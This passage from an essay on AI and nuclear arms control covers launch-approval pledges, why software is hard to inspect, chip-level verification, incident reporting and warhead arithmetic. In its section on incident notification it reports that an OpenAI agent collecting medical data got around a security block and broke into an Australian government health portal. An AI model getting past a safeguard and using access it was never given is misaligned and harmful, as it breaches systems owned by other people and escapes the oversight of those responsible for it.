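A promise to keep a human in the loop addresses one danger, that a machine could start a nuclear war without anyone choosing to. Most of the ways AI could expand nuclear arsenals involve deliberate human choices.

If American software could find 95 of every 100 Chinese missile trucks, a president could study the results for a week, personally order an attack and still keep the Lima promise in full. Chinese planners would therefore have as much reason to build more warheads as they would without the promise. Likewise, Golden Dome's missile-defence interceptors would weaken a retaliatory strike whether a person or a program fired them.

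The promise does not give leaders more time to decide, either. A leader with two minutes to react to an alarm is still in the loop, but if the alarm comes from software that the leader has no time to question, the human decision may be little more than a formality.

The promise made by the United States and China still has some value. It rules out a fully automatic launch system, which some American writers have recommended, and officers and legislators can cite it against anyone who proposes one. But it was easy to make, probably because neither country was planning such a system. A promise that required either country to cancel a program would be better evidence of restraint, though much harder to get.

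### Counting missiles and checking software

New START worked because inspectors could look at a sample of missiles and draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose a country secretly puts extra warheads on 40 of its 400 missiles, and inspectors may open ten missiles a year, chosen at random. Their chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

in the first year, and about 96 per cent after three years. The country cannot easily hide the violation between visits either, since removing a warhead takes a crew, a crane and several hours in a place that satellites can photograph.

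None of this works for software. An inspector who examines one copy of a program learns nothing about a second copy in another building. A large AI model of one terabyte takes about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of ten gigabits a second. A rule that a person must approve each launch may be a few lines of code, which a programmer can delete the day after the inspection. The only difference between software that recognises missile launchers and software that recognises lorries may be the pictures each was trained on.

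Governments have made an unverifiable promise of this kind before. In January 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their nuclear missiles at each other, which meant changing the target data in the missiles' computers. Neither could check that the other had done so, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. The promise improved relations for a while, but it would have made little difference in a crisis.

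To prove that no AI program can order a launch, a government would have to show its rival how its nuclear command and control works, and the rival could then look for weaknesses to attack. A country with a small or vulnerable force would take the greatest risk, so China has more reason than the United States to refuse.

Governments could still check some things around the software, the easiest being the readiness of nuclear forces. Satellites can detect missile trucks leaving their garages and submarines leaving port, and inspectors could put seals on the stores where a country keeps warheads separate from its missiles. A broken seal would give the other side hours or days of notice, though it would not prove an attack was coming.

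Each side might also invite the other to watch an exercise in which officers receive a false alarm and have to question it. This would be weak evidence, because the hosts could stage an exercise in which officers act carefully and then behave differently in wartime. But it would be hard to train hundreds of officers in one procedure for visitors and another for war without any of them revealing it.

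Inspectors can monitor some computing hardware, depending on the size of the site. If each chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts, a site with 100,000 chips draws 150 megawatts, enough for a city, and its cooling equipment is visible in satellite images. A hundred chips draw 150 kilowatts and fit in one room. Inspectors could therefore detect the training of the largest frontier AI models much more easily than most military uses of AI. If a program needs a tenth of a second to search one satellite image, two chips can search a million images in about 14 hours, so a limit on large data centres would do little to protect a missile truck from being found.

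### Guarantees built into chips

Some researchers want the chips to provide the evidence. In one design, a small security processor on each AI chip records the chip's work and signs the record with a secret key that the owner cannot read. Inspectors receive the records and repeat a random sample of the calculations to see whether the results match. If the owner has falsified 1 per cent of the entries, checking 300 of them gives the inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). They could run these checks on a computer that both sides trust, without seeing the owner's model or data.

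This would require two things that governments do not yet have: a processor that resists tampering by a state with good laboratories and unlimited physical access to the chip, and a complete list of chips for inspectors. Inspectors would need the list because a signed record proves nothing about unlisted chips. Millions of ordinary AI chips are already in use, including some smuggled into China, so the guarantees would become useful only as those chips wore out or their owners handed them in.

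The two governments would also have to trust the chips' designers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American company Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in a chip it sold in China. Nvidia denied the allegation. Beijing would hardly accept evidence from an American security processor as neutral, nor would Washington accept it from a Huawei one. Letting both governments examine the design and inspect the factories would resolve this distrust in principle, but they would have to cooperate on the technology for which each is trying hardest not to depend on the other.

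### Proposals for restraint and who objects to them

The most modest proposal is to turn the Lima statement into a binding pledge that includes Russia. To improve on the present wording, the pledge would have to name the people who must approve a launch and the evidence they must see, such as raw data from two independent kinds of sensor. Russia would object to any common definition of control, and the White House would object to anything that resembled global governance. The Pentagon might not object to the nuclear rule, since American law already calls for something similar, but it would worry that the rule could later spread to conventional weapons, the subject of its dispute with Anthropic. A text that covered only nuclear weapons would have the best chance of being accepted.

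Engineers could support such a pledge with "firebreaks", barriers that stop a fault or an automated reaction from spreading through a command system. For example, a warning program could send data to a screen but have no connection to the launch network, or conventional and nuclear command systems could use separate satellites. Each country could build firebreaks on its own and would benefit even if its rivals built none.

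A country that adopted these firebreaks would face objections from its own commanders. In 2024 the head of US Strategic Command saw advantages in integrating conventional and nuclear forces more closely, and separate satellites cost more than shared ones. Some firebreaks also take time. A compulsory two-minute check would cut the leader's twelve minutes in the earlier ICBM example to ten, and there was no time to spare against a missile from a nearby submarine. The delay would not harm a country that does not plan to *launch on warning*.

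Lower alert levels would reduce the danger of false alarms more than any rule about software, because a missile without a warhead cannot deliver a nuclear strike by mistake. A government would have to answer the objection of the officers responsible for silos that unarmed missiles cannot be launched on warning. In the earlier example, a country that kept its 100 silo missiles unarmed would lose the 81 extra warheads it could deliver by launching on warning. American commanders have also argued that two countries with unarmed missiles might race to arm them in a crisis, and that whichever finished first would be tempted to strike. This argument is serious for countries that depend on silos, but much weaker for a country with submarines safely at sea. China is moving towards higher readiness, although it has the most to lose from a false alarm in a system it is still building.

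Notification of AI incidents has the most support. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for fast, shared reporting. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with bans everyone could accept, such as one on using AI to make biological weapons, and then adding verification and a global alert system. One nuclear precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to inform each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, or of unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems.

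Governments can't use a channel to warn each other about an AI incident until the company involved discovers it, which can take months. In June 2026, according to CCTV, an OpenAI agent collecting medical data met a security block, found a way around it and broke into an Australian government health portal. OpenAI noticed only in August and informed Australia on 10 September. A channel could help after a slow incident such as the theft of a model, but it could be too slow in a nuclear crisis, because an ICBM arrives in half an hour.

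Intelligence agencies would object that a report reveals weaknesses. The receiving government would also have to decide whether to believe it. An attacker has a strong reason to call the first missile an accident, so a message sent during an alarm proves little unless the sender also gives up something valuable, such as the missile's destruct code.

A ban on attacking nuclear command systems, including by cyberattack, would address the fear that AI could block an order to retaliate. It would conflict with existing military plans, since counterforce planning and China's system destruction doctrine both include such attacks. Spies would also object, because the access they use to read a rival's messages would usually let them block those messages too. A government that discovered an intruder could not tell whether the intruder meant to read messages or block them.

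An easier part of this proposal would be for all three governments to adopt New START's lapsed promise not to interfere with monitoring satellites, and to extend it to early-warning satellites. This promise needs no inspectors because a government soon notices if somebody jams or blinds its satellite, although proving who did it may take longer. The strongest resistance would probably come from planners who want to blind the other side at the start of a conventional war, when the same satellites might also be guiding weapons.

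### Why China refuses numbers and America refuses caps

Trump has wanted a nuclear agreement among all three countries since his first term. China consistently refuses to join talks on reducing arsenals, arguing that its own is much smaller than the other two. The arithmetic gives that argument some force:

| Rule | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
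| Freeze at present numbers | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Everyone cuts by half | 1,850 | 2,200 | 310 |
| Everyone cuts to China's level | 620 | 620 | 620 |

A freeze would fix China's stockpile at about a sixth of the American one. Equal percentage cuts would leave China with 310 warheads. If 10 per cent of those survived a first strike and 90 per cent of the survivors worked, 28 would reach their targets in retaliation. The survival rate might rise, because the attacker would also have fewer warheads. Equal totals would suit China, but the United States would have to give up 83 per cent of its stockpile and Russia 86 per cent. A high common ceiling would avoid those cuts but let China build thousands of warheads.

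China's argument is less convincing as a reason to refuse all talks. It could exchange information, give notice of missile tests or discuss alert levels without accepting a numerical limit. It fears that openness would help an attacker find its weapons, which is reasonable for missile trucks but not for silos already visible in commercial satellite images. If Beijing waits until the arsenals are closer in size, it will keep building in the meantime. Even the 1,000 warheads that Washington expects China to have by 2030 would be only about a quarter of the present American stockpile.

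American officials argue against limits on AI on different grounds, saying that governments cannot cap software as they cap missiles, that China would cheat, and that staying ahead is the best protection. In his CNBC interview, Bessent called American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models and insisted that the military understanding was unrelated to that competition.

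The argument is sound for software, for the same reasons that software is hard to inspect. It is less sound for hardware, and American policy does not follow it there, since Washington already restricts which chips China may buy. In the same interview, Bessent named Nvidia's H200 as the most advanced chip available to China under licence and said that Chinese industry was probably many years behind. If export controls can slow a rival's AI, limits on hardware have some effect. But China sees these controls as an attempt to hold it back and would want them loosened in exchange for accepting an agreed limit.

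The weapons and sensors that AI needs to threaten nuclear forces are easier to count than AI itself. Software cannot follow a missile truck without radar satellites, and it cannot stop a warhead without an interceptor. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited interceptors for thirty years. A modern version might cap interceptors in orbit, which China and Russia could count with telescopes and radar. The cap would address their objection to Golden Dome, and in return the United States could ask for limits on new silos. But Trump would have to accept the cap, and he has made Golden Dome one of his main defence projects.
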